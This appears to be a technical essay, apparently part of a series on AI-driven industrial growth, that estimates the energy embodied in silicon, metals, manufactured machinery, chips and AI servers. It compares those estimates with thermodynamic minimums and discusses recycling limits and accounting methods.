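Silicon production begins in an arc furnace, which heats quartz with coal, coke or wood chips. The carbon removes the oxygen from the quartz as carbon monoxide. This takes about 12 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of silicon (43 MJ), and the carbon that reacts accounts for another 28 MJ. The total is 71 MJ/kg, a little over twice the minimum, and the product is about 99% pure.

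Solar cells and chips need far purer silicon. Manufacturers usually purify it with the Siemens process. They turn the silicon into a liquid compound containing chlorine, distill the liquid, and let its vapor deposit silicon on rods that an electric current heats to about 1,100°C. The rods grow for days and radiate heat the whole time. The resulting polysilicon consists of many small crystals.

Chinese producers used an average of 6.8 kg of coal equivalent per kg of polysilicon in 2025, according to China Photovoltaic Industry Association figures in OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. That is 199 MJ/kg, at 29.3 MJ per kg of coal equivalent. This figure is for delivered energy, because Chinese standards convert a kilowatt-hour of electricity at 3.6 MJ.

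TaiyangNews' *China Updates Solar PV Energy Consumption & Efficiency Standards* reports the association's average for 2024 as 7.4 kg of coal equivalent, but SMM's *Major Policy Energy Consumption for PV Polysilicon Rod Pulling and Slicing Tightened* gives 6.69, probably because SMM counts only electricity. SMM calls its figure electricity consumption, and InfoLink's *Polysilicon energy standard issued* says electricity makes up about 90% of the energy for this kind of polysilicon. Ninety percent of 7.4 is 6.66, which is close to SMM's figure.

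The energy needed to make polysilicon is still falling quickly, unlike that for steel. In early 2025 the association expected the average to reach 6.5 by 2030, but a year later it moved that date up to 2026. Fluidized-bed production could save much more. In this process, silicon from silane gas builds up on small floating grains at a lower temperature than on the Siemens rods. InfoLink estimates that producers using it need 3.7 to 4.2 kg of coal equivalent per kg of silicon, or 108 to 123 MJ/kg.

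Most solar cells also need a single crystal. Manufacturers melt the polysilicon and slowly pull a crystal out of the melt, which took 22.3 kilowatt-hours (80 MJ) per kilogram in 2024. Heating and melting the silicon takes only about 3 MJ of this. Most of the rest escapes from the furnace as heat during the pull.

Together, the three stages take about 350 MJ of delivered energy per kilogram, or 260 MJ with fluidized-bed polysilicon. Neither figure accounts for silicon lost during processing. On a coal-fired grid, delivering 350 MJ would take nearly 1,000 MJ of primary energy. These figures also exclude making chips from the finished crystal, which adds much more energy.

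### Practice against the minimum

All figures in this table are in MJ/kg of delivered energy, and practice includes the carbon that furnaces and anodes consume.

| Material | Typical practice | Best practice | Minimum, no carbon credited | Minimum, carbon credited | Typical practice ÷ minimum without carbon credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel (blast furnace) | 25 | 16 | 6.6 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Aluminum | 80 | 78 | 29 | 18 | 2.7 |
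| Copper | 37 | – | 2.0 from oxide, below 0 from sulfide | below 0 | 18 from oxide |
| Silicon (single crystal) | 350 | 260 | 30 | 16 | 11 |

Best practice for steel is Worrell and colleagues' 14.8 plus an allowance for mining. For aluminum it combines Chinese smelting with average alumina.

Steel and aluminum production uses close to the minimum energy partly because the chemical reactions themselves need so much energy that waste is a smaller share of the total. The ores are also rich, so miners move only a few kilograms of rock per kilogram of metal. Smelters run day and night and use large vessels, which lose little heat for their size. Energy is such a large part of smelting costs that operators have had good reason to save it.

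Producing copper and silicon takes far more energy than the theoretical minimum, for reasons that have little to do with chemistry. In theory, gathering copper from rock at a concentration of 0.5% would take only about 0.3 MJ/kg, even if the copper were scattered as single atoms. Mills use 11 MJ/kg because they have to break all of the rock to reach the small part that is copper, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. Removing the last 1% of impurities from silicon takes about 0.005 MJ/kg in theory, while the Siemens process uses 199 MJ/kg. The excess comes from repeatedly evaporating the material and keeping it hot for days while it grows.

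So the energy needed to produce silicon could physically fall several-fold, whereas the energy needed for steel and aluminum cannot fall by more than a factor of three or four. But producers may not find a practical way to make silicon with less energy. Binder gives the example of titanium, which is still made by an old, energy-intensive process because every attempt to replace it has failed.

Binder made the same comparison for 123 materials, with embodied energies from an engineering handbook (Ashby, 2021) and minimums from standard chemical tables. Most of the minimums are between a few and a few tens of MJ/kg. Eleven are negative, mostly for metals from sulfide ores. The handbook counts primary energy, so the gaps in Binder's chart are wider than they would be in an electric economy.

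Binder concludes from Worrell and colleagues' figures that the best iron and aluminum plants use within a factor of about two of the minimum energy, and that this ratio has barely changed in decades. A factor of two is roughly right for steel but too low for aluminum, whose ratio is nearer 2.7 when the anodes are included. The claim that the ratio has barely changed is true for steel since 2007, but not since the 1960s.

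Binder also points out that the last energy savings are expensive, because extra heat recovery and tighter control need more elaborate plants. This matters more to a fast-growing industry. A smelter that uses 5% less electricity but takes twice as much steel to build may well slow growth, because the industry has to build the smelter before it can save any electricity.

Some of Binder's inputs are hard to reconcile with these figures. Binder puts steel at 13 MJ/kg with current processes, which is below the best-practice figure for 2007. For the silicon switches in power converters, Binder gives a current value of 66 MJ/kg and a minimum of 8, without explaining either. Crediting carbon cannot account for the 8, because it lowers the minimum for silicon only from 30 to 16. Both values are several times too low for pure silicon, but they might make sense if a switch is only about a quarter silicon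 by weight and the rest is mostly copper, ceramic and plastic.

### Why scrap cannot feed a fast-growing industry

Scrap metal has already had its oxygen removed, so recycling it mostly means melting it. In the best plants, making steel from scrap takes 2.6 MJ/kg of delivered energy, 82% less than the 14.8 MJ/kg needed to make it from ore. The saving in primary energy is only 63%, because scrap furnaces run mainly on electricity. For aluminum, Worrell and colleagues give 2.5 MJ/kg from scrap and 70.6 MJ/kg from ore, a saving of 96%. Recycling copper takes 5.5 MJ/kg in the German model, 40% less than smelting and refining concentrate. Recycling also avoids mining, so the saving is about 85% compared with Binder's figure of 37 MJ/kg.

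If scrap were plentiful, recycling would save more energy than any likely improvement in smelting. Today scrap supplies about a third of steel and aluminum. The trade news site Fashion Value Chain reports an industry estimate that steelmakers use around 630 million tonnes of recycled steel a year. They produced 1,849 million tonnes of crude steel in 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Aluminium Industry Net-Zero Tracker* (2024) puts the recycled share of aluminum at 36%.

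The share cannot stay that high in an industry that doubles quickly, because scrap comes from things that people made long ago, when output was smaller. If output grows at a rate λ and products last *T* years, old products can supply at most this fraction of the metal:

*scrap share = exp(−λT)*

If output grows 3% a year and products last 35 years, recycled metal from discarded products makes up 35% of supply, close to its share today. If output doubles every year and products last 20 years, that share falls to about one part in a million. Factory offcuts are recycled much sooner, but they add nothing to the total because the industry has only just smelted that metal.

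Products with short lives would help a little by returning scrap sooner. If machines lasted one year and output doubled every year, scrap could cover half of the demand. If output doubled every two months and machines still lasted one year, the share would fall to a sixty-fourth.

A young industry could also use other people's scrap, as Turkey does. Turkey imports more scrap than any other country, and its mills make steel with 86.8% recycled metal. But an automated industry that needed a million tonnes of steel in its first year and doubled annually would, by its eleventh year, need more than all the scrap the world's steelmakers now use. From then on, it would have to get nearly all its metal from ore.

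## Energy added in turning refined materials into finished machines

Steelworks and smelters sell slabs, bars and ingots, which factories then shape, harden, coat and assemble. The manufacturing multiplier is the embodied energy of the finished machine divided by that of the refined materials it contains. It would be 1 if manufacturing took no energy and wasted no material. If steel took 25 MJ/kg to produce and the multiplier were 2, a machine made of that steel would embody 50 MJ/kg.

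### From ingot to machine

Rolling mills squeeze hot slabs into plate and bar. Foundries pour molten metal into molds, while forges press or hammer hot metal into shape. Machine tools then cut the rough parts to their exact dimensions. Gears and other parts that must resist wear undergo heat treatment, usually heating in a furnace followed by rapid cooling in oil or water. The last steps are painting or plating, assembly and a test run. The factory also needs heating, lighting and ventilation.

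The table below gives the energy each process uses as electricity or heat. The rolling and sheet-forming figures come from *A Robust Sustainability Assessment Methodology for Aircraft Parts* (2024). The two "at least" figures follow from the heat capacity of iron. The rest come from *Thermodynamic Analysis of Resources Used in Manufacturing Processes* (Gutowski and Sekulic, 2011).

| Process | Energy (MJ/kg) |
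|---|---|
| Cutting aluminum alloys, per kg removed | 0.14–0.36 |
| Hot rolling | 0.25 |
| Cutting steel, per kg removed | 0.26–1.15 |
| Heating steel to 850°C for hardening | at least 0.6 |
| Heating steel to 1,200°C for forging | at least 0.8 |
| Melting iron in an electric furnace | 2.1–3.6 |
| Molding plastic | 3 |
| Stretching sheet metal over a form, or pressing it with fluid | 14 |
| Shaping sheet metal with a small moving tool | 46 |
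| Depositing pure silicon from vapor | about 1,000 |
| Growing carbon nanotubes | about 32,000 |

The hot rolling figure presumably leaves out the furnace that heats the slab, because that heat alone is about 0.8 MJ/kg. The figure for plastic covers only the molding machine. Adding the equipment that mixes and dries the plastic, and counting electricity as primary energy, raises it to about 20 MJ/kg.

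### Why slow processes use so much energy

Gutowski and Sekulic describe the electricity use of most manufacturing equipment with one equation:

*energy per kilogram = idle power ÷ throughput + k*

Idle power runs the pumps, fans, heaters and computers that have to stay on whenever the machine is ready to work. The constant *k* is the energy it takes to cut, melt or bend each kilogram. An idle power of 10 kilowatts adds 0.36 MJ/kg if the machine processes 100 kg an hour, 36 MJ/kg at 1 kg an hour, and 36,000 MJ/kg at 1 gram an hour.

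Gutowski and Sekulic compared 26 manufacturing processes and found that many machines draw 5 to 50 kilowatts, but their throughput varies by ten orders of magnitude. Slow, fine work therefore takes far more energy per kilogram. The extreme cases in their data are growing thin oxide layers on silicon and using electric sparks to drill cooling channels in turbine blades. MIT News reported that newer processes use 1,000 to a million times as much energy per pound as traditional ones.

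Above about 10 kg an hour, energy use levels off at 1 to 10 MJ/kg, the lower end of which is roughly the heat needed to melt iron or aluminum. Even fast processes use well over the physical minimum. Melting iron takes at least 0.9 MJ/kg of electricity, so the furnaces in the table are 25 to 43% efficient. Stretching aluminum until it breaks takes at most about 0.1 MJ/kg, less than a hundredth of what the stretch-forming machine uses. On one car maker's machining line, cutting accounted for at most 14.8% of the electricity. If that share held for steel generally, removing a kilogram of steel would take 1.8 to 7.8 MJ in total.

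Slow processes also have the most room to improve, because higher throughput spreads the idle power over more product. The 1,000 MJ/kg figure for silicon was for electronic-grade material in 2011. Chinese producers of solar-grade silicon now average 199 MJ/kg, mostly using the same kind of vapor deposition. Solar cells tolerate more impurities than chips, but larger reactors that deposit more silicon per hour probably explain part of the difference.

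### Metal that ends up as scrap

If a factory cuts a 1 kg steel part from a 2 kg block, producing the steel takes 50 MJ instead of 25. The extra 25 MJ is more than most conventional manufacturing processes use. For aluminum, the same waste adds 80 MJ.

Estimates of how much metal factories lose vary widely. Schischke, Hohwieler and colleagues (2012), in *Energy-Using Product Group Analysis*, a study for the European Union's ecodesign rules, assume that 15% of the sheet metal for a large machining center becomes scrap. Hertwich and Jiang (2025), in *The carbon footprint of machine tools and metal working machinery*, cite a study of metal parts in which production removed or spilled 40 to 60% of the metal. Only 10% of the metal was necessary for the parts to do their job, and the remainder was there because designers had made them stronger than necessary. Lighter designs might therefore save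 as much metal as less wasteful cutting, but the saving would appear as a lighter machine, not a lower multiplier.

Scrap matters more than process energy only where factories fail to recycle it. Melting scrap into new steel takes as little as 2.6 MJ/kg, so if the spare kilogram goes straight back to the furnace and replaces steel from ore, the waste adds about 3 MJ instead of 25. Factories don't recover everything, since fine chips oxidize when they melt and mixed alloys are hard to separate. But an industry short of energy would have a strong reason to sort its scrap.

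### The multiplier of a press brake

A press brake bends sheet metal. Schischke and colleagues give an inventory for a hydraulic one with a 7.5-kilowatt motor that can bend sheets up to 3 meters wide. The machine contains 7,841 kg of iron and steel, 21 kg of aluminum and 10 kg of plastics and composites.

Schischke and colleagues calculate that the materials take 138,115 MJ of primary energy and manufacturing takes 1,343 MJ, which makes the multiplier 1.01. That can't be right, because the manufacturing energy comes to only 0.17 MJ per kg of machine. Melting a kilogram of iron takes more than ten times as much, and delivering the machine to the customer takes 16 times as much. They used a standard spreadsheet for all kinds of products, and it appears to treat steel sections as finished parts. The spreadsheet's standard processes clearly leave out most of the work of building this machine,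 although Schischke and colleagues expected them to represent machine building properly.

The figures above allow a rough correction. The following table gives delivered energy in gigajoules (GJ, thousands of MJ). It uses 25 MJ/kg for iron and steel, 80 for aluminum and an assumed 100 for plastics. In the low-waste case, 15% of the purchased metal becomes scrap and all the processes together take 1 MJ per kg of purchased metal. In the high-waste case, half becomes scrap and the processes take 10 MJ/kg.

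| Item | Low waste (GJ) | High waste (GJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Iron and steel in the machine | 196 | 196 |
| Aluminum and plastics in the machine | 3 | 3 |
| Metal lost as scrap | 35 | 198 |
| Process energy | 9 | 157 |
| **Total** | **243** | **554** |
| **Multiplier** | **1.2** | **2.8** |
| **Multiplier if all scrap is remelted** | **1.1** | **1.9** |

The press brake is probably closer to the low-waste case. Nearly four-fifths of its weight is structural steel, which a factory can cut and weld with little machining. A gearbox would be closer to the high-waste case, because each gear starts as a solid blank and needs cutting, hardening and grinding.

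Without recycling, scrap adds more energy than the processes do in both the low-waste and high-waste cases. With full recycling, it adds about 4 GJ in the low-waste case and 20 GJ in the high-waste case, less than the processes add.

### What industry-wide data imply

Another approach starts from the whole industry. Hertwich and Jiang traced the greenhouse gas emissions from making machinery using US input-output tables for 2012, which record what each industry buys from every other. For machine tools, materials caused 53% of the emissions, which implies a multiplier of 1 ÷ 0.53, or 1.9. Across the six types of machinery and tooling they studied, the share ranged from 46 to 62%, implying multipliers of 1.6 to 2.2. *Critical Review of Climate and Resource Costs and Benefits of Machinery* (Hertwich, Liu and Jiang, 2025) gives a similar share, 57%, for all machinery worldwide in 2015.

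The machine-tool figure needs two adjustments before it can be used in a growth calculation. About 11% of the emissions came from wear on the factories' own buildings and equipment. A model that already counts the energy to build factories should leave this out, which lowers the multiplier to 1.7. But the 53% covers all the metal the factories bought, including scrap. If 15% of that metal became scrap, the multiplier relative to the metal in the finished machines would be 2.0, before any credit for recycling.

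These are also ratios of emissions, and ratios of energy would differ somewhat. In 2012, a megajoule of US electricity caused more emissions than a megajoule of coal, but took two to three megajoules of primary energy to generate. Factories that build machines rely more on electricity than blast furnaces do. The multiplier is therefore probably a little lower in delivered energy, and a little higher in primary energy, than in emissions.

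The industry-wide figure for manufacturing energy is still higher than the press brake estimate. The fair comparison is with all the metal purchased, including scrap. On that basis, the figure is 1.04 to 1.4 for the press brake and 1.7 for machine tools. Part of the gap is probably energy that step-by-step estimates tend to miss, such as energy used by suppliers of components and services. These "other inputs" accounted for 13% of the emissions from machine tools.

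Published assessments of single machines probably have the same bias. *The life cycle climate impacts of industry-specific machinery technologies* (Arias-Castillo and Viere, 2026) reviewed 86 of them. Several simplified or left out assembly and material yields, and many described the machine's use in more detail than its manufacture. Hertwich, Liu and Jiang call machinery the least researched major part of material consumption.

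A multiplier of 1.7 to 2 therefore seems reasonable for ordinary machinery, though the evidence is thin. A machine made mostly of steel would then embody about 43 to 50 MJ/kg of delivered energy, around half the 100 MJ/kg used in the earlier example of machines that double along with their power plants.

### How far the multiplier could fall

Since the multiplier cannot go below 1, perfect manufacturing would cut such a machine's embodied energy by 40 to 50%. Any further savings have to come from the materials or from lighter designs.

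Near-net-shape casting produces a part so close to its final shape that little metal has to be removed. In the press brake table, reducing the share of metal scrapped from 50% to 15% saves 163 GJ if no scrap is recycled, but only 17 GJ if all of it is remelted. Less cutting also saves process energy. However, builders of heavy machines already cast much of what they can. The large machining center that Schischke and colleagues describe weighs 25.8 tonnes, of which 16 tonnes is cast iron.

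*A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) suggests that robots could reduce waste by automating more steps and finding defects early, before a factory uses more energy on a bad part. Robots could also work in dimmer, colder buildings. That might save a fair amount of energy, because *Environmental Analysis of Milling Machine Tool Use in Various Manufacturing Environments* found that heating, ventilation, lighting and cutting were the main sources of emissions from using two milling machines. But precise machining needs a steady temperature, because metal expands as it warms.

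Round-the-clock operation saves the energy that machines use while they wait for work. A foundry may keep a furnace full of molten iron hot over a weekend, which is one reason some furnaces use 3.6 MJ/kg while others use 2.1. But saving even the full difference of 1.5 MJ/kg would lower the multiplier of a steel machine by only 0.06. Longer hours also don't reduce the energy per part used by pumps and fans that have to run during cutting; only faster cutting does. The main benefit of continuous operation is that the industry needs fewer machines for the same output. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* already includes this benefit, since its payback times are for factories running at emergency levels of utilization.

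Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, builds parts in layers, often by melting metal powder with a laser. It wastes little metal, needs no molds or dies, and can make light, hollow shapes that a cutting tool could not make, but it is slow. A small laser printer might draw 3 kilowatts and build 0.1 kg an hour, so printing would use 108 MJ/kg. Producing the steel takes only 25 MJ/kg, so a printed steel part would embody about 133 MJ/kg, not counting the energy to make the powder.

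Suppose machining takes 3 MJ per kilogram of the starting block. Without recycling the chips, printing a part saves energy only when the block would have weighed nearly five times as much as the finished part, or about 20 times as much if all the chips are recycled. Printing a lighter design reduces the energy needed, but often not enough to use less than machining. A half-kilogram printed bracket would take about 67 MJ, while a 1 kg bracket cut from a 2 kg block takes 56 MJ even without recycling.

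*Critical Review on the Sustainability of Metal Additive Manufacturing* recommends powder-bed printing for short runs of small, light and complex parts. For repairs and large parts, it recommends directed energy deposition, which feeds metal into a melted spot on the surface. Repair is probably the best use of metal printing for an industry trying to save energy. Even at 133 MJ/kg, adding 1 kg of metal to a worn 50 kg shaft would take about a tenth of the energy embodied in the steel for a new shaft.

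Measurements are still scarce. *Comparing environmental impacts of metal additive manufacturing to conventional manufacturing* (2021) found that a major materials database had too little information on printing because few studies existed. The idle-power equation implies that faster printers, such as those with several lasers, would use less energy per kilogram. For now, slow printing may limit growth more than energy use does. At 0.1 kg an hour, a one-tonne printer running nonstop would take about 14 months to print its own weight in metal.

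## Energy embodied in chips, sensors and control electronics

Manufacturing roughly doubles the energy embodied in the materials of ordinary machinery, but multiplies it by about a hundred for a computer chip. A chip factory starts with a wafer, a thin polished disc of single-crystal silicon, and builds circuits on it in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a film, print a pattern on it with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted parts and wash off the residue. A saw then cuts the finished wafer into small rectangles called dies, and another plant seals each die in a package with metal contacts.

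### Why chips take so much energy

Chips need purer silicon than solar cells do, and making them wastes more of it. Williams, Ayres and Heller (2002), in *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip*, tallied the energy used to make a memory chip, starting from quartz. They found that making a kilogram of finished wafer took 2,130 kilowatt-hours of electricity (7,700 MJ), about 160 times as much as making a kilogram of raw silicon, partly because each kilogram of wafer required 9.4 kg of raw silicon.

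Everything that touches the wafer has to be very pure too. A square centimeter of wafer weighs 0.16 grams, but processing it took about 20 kg of purified water, 45 grams of chemicals and 450 grams of gases, mostly nitrogen.

Chips at that time went through 100 to 200 process steps, and newer ones need more. imec, a Belgian chip research institute, estimates that making a wafer of 2-nanometer chips takes 3.46 times as much electricity as making one of 28-nanometer chips (smaller numbers mean finer circuits).

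A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fans and chillers run constantly to keep the air clean and at a steady temperature. In one breakdown Williams and colleagues cite, ventilation and chilling used 46% of a chip factory's energy and the process machines used 35%. The machines' share now seems larger, at around 56% according to interface's *Semiconductor Emission Explorer*.

Lithography is one reason chips take so much energy to make. The newest scanners print with extreme ultraviolet light, made by firing a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second. Less than 2% of the energy reaches the wafer, according to TechInsights' *Breaking Down the Environment 'Budgets' of Chipmaking*, and the think tank interface estimates that these scanners use about ten times as much electricity as the previous kind. They can still save energy overall, because one exposure replaces several. imec (2025) found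 that switching to them lowered the energy used per wafer for 7-nanometer chips.

### The memory chip of 2002

Williams and colleagues studied a 32-megabyte memory chip that weighed 2 grams in its package and used 1.6 square centimeters of wafer. Their data give these totals, with a kilowatt-hour of electricity counted as 3.6 MJ delivered or 10.7 MJ primary:

| Stage (MJ per chip) | Delivered | Primary |
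|---|---|---|
| Making the silicon wafer | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Making the chemicals | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Building the circuits | 10.2 | 27.3 |
| Packaging | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| Copper and epoxy in the package | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total** | **16.7** | **41.4** |

The 1.7 kg in the title is the combined weight of the fossil fuel needed to make and run the chip and 72 grams of chemicals. Williams and colleagues called their result a lower bound because they had energy data only for ordinary industrial chemicals, not the purer grades used in chipmaking. If those grades took as much energy to distill as the silicon compound in the wafer process, the chemicals would need 39 MJ of primary energy and the total would nearly double.

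The packaged chip takes about 8,300 MJ/kg of delivered energy. The bare die weighs only 0.19 grams, so the figure for the die alone, without the packaging stages, is about 75,000 MJ/kg. In a growth calculation, energy per kilogram is just a convenient way to reach a machine's total energy, and it works as long as the energy and the weight refer to the same object. Farhang Shadman, who directed a research center partly funded by the chip industry, objected in Salon (2002) that weight is not a logical basis for comparison, since any high-technology product will look bad per kilogram. That is a fair point about environmental impact, but it doesn't affect the growth calculation.

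### From wafer to processor today

Gallagher, Ragnarsson and Rolin (2024), in *Climate-aware semiconductor manufacturing and what that means to lithography*, report imec's estimate that producing a 3-nanometer wafer emits greenhouse gases equivalent to 1,941 kg of carbon dioxide (CO2e). Electricity accounts for 53% of this, at 0.509 kg CO2e per kilowatt-hour, which implies about 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer. A standard wafer is 300 mm across, so each square centimeter takes 2.9 kilowatt-hours (10 MJ), nearly twice the 1.5 kilowatt-hours that Williams and colleagues used.

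The energy per chip also depends on how many dies work. A common formula for the working share is

*yield = [(1 − exp(−AD)) ÷ (AD)]²*

where *A* is the die's area and *D* is the number of defects per square centimeter. ADEME's *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), a study from the French environment agency, assumes 0.1 defects per square centimeter. At that rate, 91% of dies measuring 1 square centimeter work, but only 46% of dies measuring 8.26 square centimeters, the size of NVIDIA's A100 processor for AI.

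A wafer holds about 640 of the small dies or 62 of the large ones. On a 3-nanometer wafer, a working small die would therefore take about 12.5 MJ of electricity to make, and a working large one, with eight times the area, would take about 250 MJ, or twenty times as much. Chipmakers can use some flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts, so the real gap is probably smaller, but an industry short of energy would still have a reason to prefer small chips.

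A processor needs memory, a circuit board, voltage converters and a heat sink to work. ADEME took apart a 1.509 kg A100 card containing all of these and estimated that making it took 1,680 MJ of non-renewable primary energy, or about 1,110 MJ/kg. In *More than Carbon*, a related study of the same card model, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) attribute 80% of the fossil energy to the processor and its memory. The heat sink is almost pure copper, so it adds a lot of weight but little energy.

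### Converting carbon into energy

Most chipmakers publish carbon footprints but not energy use. ADEME reports both for the A100, with 1,680 MJ of primary energy and 126 kg of CO2e, or 13.3 MJ per kilogram of CO2e. Nearly all the energy used in chipmaking is electricity, so dividing by 2.5 gives a rough figure for delivered energy of 5.3 MJ per kilogram of CO2e.

The imec wafer provides a check on the ratio of energy to carbon footprint. If the factory destroys its waste process gases, which warm the climate but have little to do with energy use, the wafer's footprint falls to 1,420 kg of CO2-equivalent. Making the wafer takes 7,300 MJ of electricity, or 5.1 MJ per kilogram of footprint. The ratio holds only where fossil fuels generate most of the electricity. With French power, the same wafer takes just as much energy but has a footprint of 522 kg.

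This conversion makes it possible to compare objects that different groups have measured:

| What goes on the scale | Delivered energy (MJ/kg) | Primary energy (MJ/kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare memory die, 2002 | 75,000 | 184,000 |
| Packaged memory chip, 2002 | 8,300 | 20,700 |
| L4, a small processor card | 1,800 | 4,500 |
| A100 card with heat sink | 450 | 1,110 |
| Baseboard with eight B200 processors | 380 | 950 |

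The B200 row uses NVIDIA's figures of 2,274 kg of CO2e and a weight of 32 kg. The L4 row uses ADEME's weight of 0.169 kg and its estimate of 57.5 kg of CO2e, reported in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production* (Morand, Névéol and Ligozat, 2026). An L4 embodies less than half as much energy as an A100 but weighs only a ninth as much, presumably because it needs far less metal for cooling.

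Bare circuit boards take much less energy to make than chips of the same area. *EcoServe* (2025), a study of AI servers, uses an emissions factor of 0.048 for board area, apparently in kilograms of CO2e per square centimeter. That converts to about 0.26 MJ of delivered energy per square centimeter, a fortieth of the electricity used to make the same area of 3-nanometer wafer.

Estimates for a single product can still differ substantially. Morand and colleagues put NVIDIA's H100 at 225 kg of CO2e, while NVIDIA's *PCF Summary for HGX H100* implies 164 kg. The largest difference is in memory, which Morand and colleagues put at 176 kg and NVIDIA at 68 kg. The 176 kg figure is based on the average data density of memory chips from 2015 to 2021, which is probably too low for newer chips.

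For the processor itself, however, Morand and colleagues give a lower figure than NVIDIA, 16 kg against 41.5 kg. They multiply the area of one die by a fixed factor, which seems to leave out most of the failed dies. Dividing the imec wafer's 1,420 kg among 29 working dies gives 49 kg each, much closer to NVIDIA's figure.

Newer graphics cards tend to embody more energy. Morand and colleagues estimate that the footprint of NVIDIA's workstation cards rose from about 50 kg of CO2e in 2013 to about 200 kg for recent models. But performance has risen faster. According to NVIDIA, the embodied carbon per unit of computation fell by 24% from the H100 to the B200.

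### Sensors, motor drives and power supplies

There is much less data on the rest of a robot's electronics. NVIDIA had no carbon footprint data even for its Jetson modules, small computers often used in robots, when a customer asked in the forum thread *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Data for AGX Xavier Industrial*.

A camera's main electronic part is its image sensor, a silicon chip that is usually of an older and simpler generation than an AI processor. The 2002 memory chip took about 10 MJ of delivered energy per square centimeter of wafer, including packaging. At that rate, a sensor that uses half a square centimeter would embody about 5 MJ. A depth sensor typically has two cameras, or one special sensor and a laser, so 10 MJ is a reasonable guess. Ten cameras and four depth sensors would then embody about 90 MJ, plus a little for lenses and housings. An A100 card embodies about 670 MJ,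 so the sensors would matter little even if this guess were several times too low.

A motor drive controls a motor by switching its current on and off thousands of times a second. It contains power transistors, capacitors, a small control chip and a good deal of copper. Two kinds of related equipment suggest a range:

- Tailpipe, which estimates the footprint of cloud computing, uses 24.3 kg of CO2e per kilogram for server power supplies. That converts to about 130 MJ/kg of delivered energy. The true figure could be up to twice as high, because power supplies contain a lot of metal, and smelters that burn coal use more energy per kilogram of CO2e than chip factories do.
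- The voltage converters on the A100 weigh about 25 grams in total and account for roughly 6% of the card's footprint, which implies about 1,700 MJ/kg. Falk and colleagues had no proper data on how these parts are made and regard their estimate as a lower bound.

Motor drives are probably nearer the low end, since their weight includes connectors and metal for cooling. Binder's 66 MJ/kg for the silicon switches in power converters looks low compared with either figure.

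### When electronics are 2% of a machine

Suppose electronics make up 2% of a machine's mass and the other 98% embodies 50 MJ/kg of delivered energy, the upper figure for a machine made mostly of steel. Each kilogram of machine then contains 49 MJ of ordinary parts plus the following:

| Case | Electronics (MJ/kg) | Whole machine (MJ/kg) | Share from electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: like a server power supply | 130 | 52 | 5% |
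| Middle: like an A100 card | 450 | 58 | 16% |
| High: like an L4 card | 1,800 | 85 | 42% |

The low and middle cases are more plausible than the high one. A 75 kg machine would carry 1.5 kg of electronics. If 1.3 kg of that were drives and power supplies at 130 MJ/kg and 0.2 kg were a computing board at 1,800 MJ/kg, the electronics would average about 350 MJ/kg and account for about an eighth of the machine's embodied energy. If all 1.5 kg were packaged memory chips at 8,300 MJ/kg, the share would be 77%, but the machine would have to contain 750 such chips and no boards, wires or heat sinks.

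### A robot's share of a server

A robot may also rely on computers in a data center. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* estimates that one server with eight processors could replace over a hundred workers. This assumes that matching a human brain takes a million billion operations per second, the central estimate in a 2020 report by Carlsmith, and that each worker works 2,000 hours a year. A robot that works around the clock works more than four times as many hours, so it needs about a thirtieth of a server.

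NVIDIA's B200 baseboard has embodied carbon of 2,274 kg CO2e, and *EcoServe* attributes over half of an AI server's embodied carbon to the host computer, mainly its memory, storage and mainboard. The whole server would therefore come to at least 4,500 kg, or about 24,000 MJ of delivered energy. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives similar totals for Google's own AI servers, which work out to 3,500 and 4,700 kg per server for the two newest models, plus about 900 kg for each server's share of the data-center building.

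A thirtieth of the server's 24,000 MJ is 800 MJ. The 75 kg machine itself embodies about 4,350 MJ in the middle case, so its share of the server would be 16% of the combined total. Servers wear out or become obsolete sooner than most machinery, but if the fleet doubled every year and each server lasted three years, only an eighth of new servers would be replacements.

The least certain number here is the computing power each robot needs, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans four orders of magnitude. If robots needed ten times the central estimate, each one's share of a server would embody 8,000 MJ, nearly twice as much as the robot itself. If they needed a tenth of the estimate, that share would embody 80 MJ. Better chips would lower all these figures. Schneider and colleagues found that embodied carbon per unit of computation fell by two-thirds between Google's 2020 and 2024 chips of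 the same class.

Running the server takes much more energy than building it. Binder's server draws about 12 kilowatts, so one robot's share, a thirtieth of the server, draws 400 watts. In 23 days, that share uses as much energy as the 800 MJ it took to build. Solar panels that supply an average of 400 watts and have an energy payback time of one year would embody about 12,600 MJ, or 16 times as much as the share of the server they power.

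## Why two ways of counting embodied energy disagree

The estimated energy needed to build machinery is lower for a single press brake than for the US machine-tool industry, partly because the two estimates used different methods. Process analysis adds up measurements from each production step. Input-output analysis traces the purchases in a national input-output table back to fuel. The difference in method may also explain part of the gap between Fraunhofer's payback time of about one year for solar panels and the 1.6 years that Binder derives from US input-output tables.

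### Process analysis

To calculate the embodied energy of a gearbox, an engineer lists what the gearbox factory uses for each unit, such as kilograms of steel and kilowatt-hours of electricity. The engineer then does the same for the steelworks, the mine and so on, adding the energy used at each step, and stops when the remaining suppliers look too small to matter. Each of them may well be small, but there are a great many. Leaving out the energy they use always makes the total too low, and this shortfall is called the truncation error.

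Most analysts now take suppliers' figures from databases such as ecoinvent, which links thousands of processes. A computer can follow these links through any number of suppliers, but the total will still miss any input that nobody entered. Services such as insurance and cleaning are often left out.

### Input-output analysis

Lenzen, in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI*, gives the standard formula:

*M = Q(I − A)⁻¹*

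*Q* lists the energy each industry uses directly per dollar of output. *A* is a square table (a matrix) of the dollars of each input an industry buys to make a dollar of output. *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the power −1 means the matrix inverse, the equivalent of dividing. *M* is the total energy per dollar of each finished product. It equals the infinite sum *Q + QA + QA² + …*, in which each term adds one more round of suppliers.

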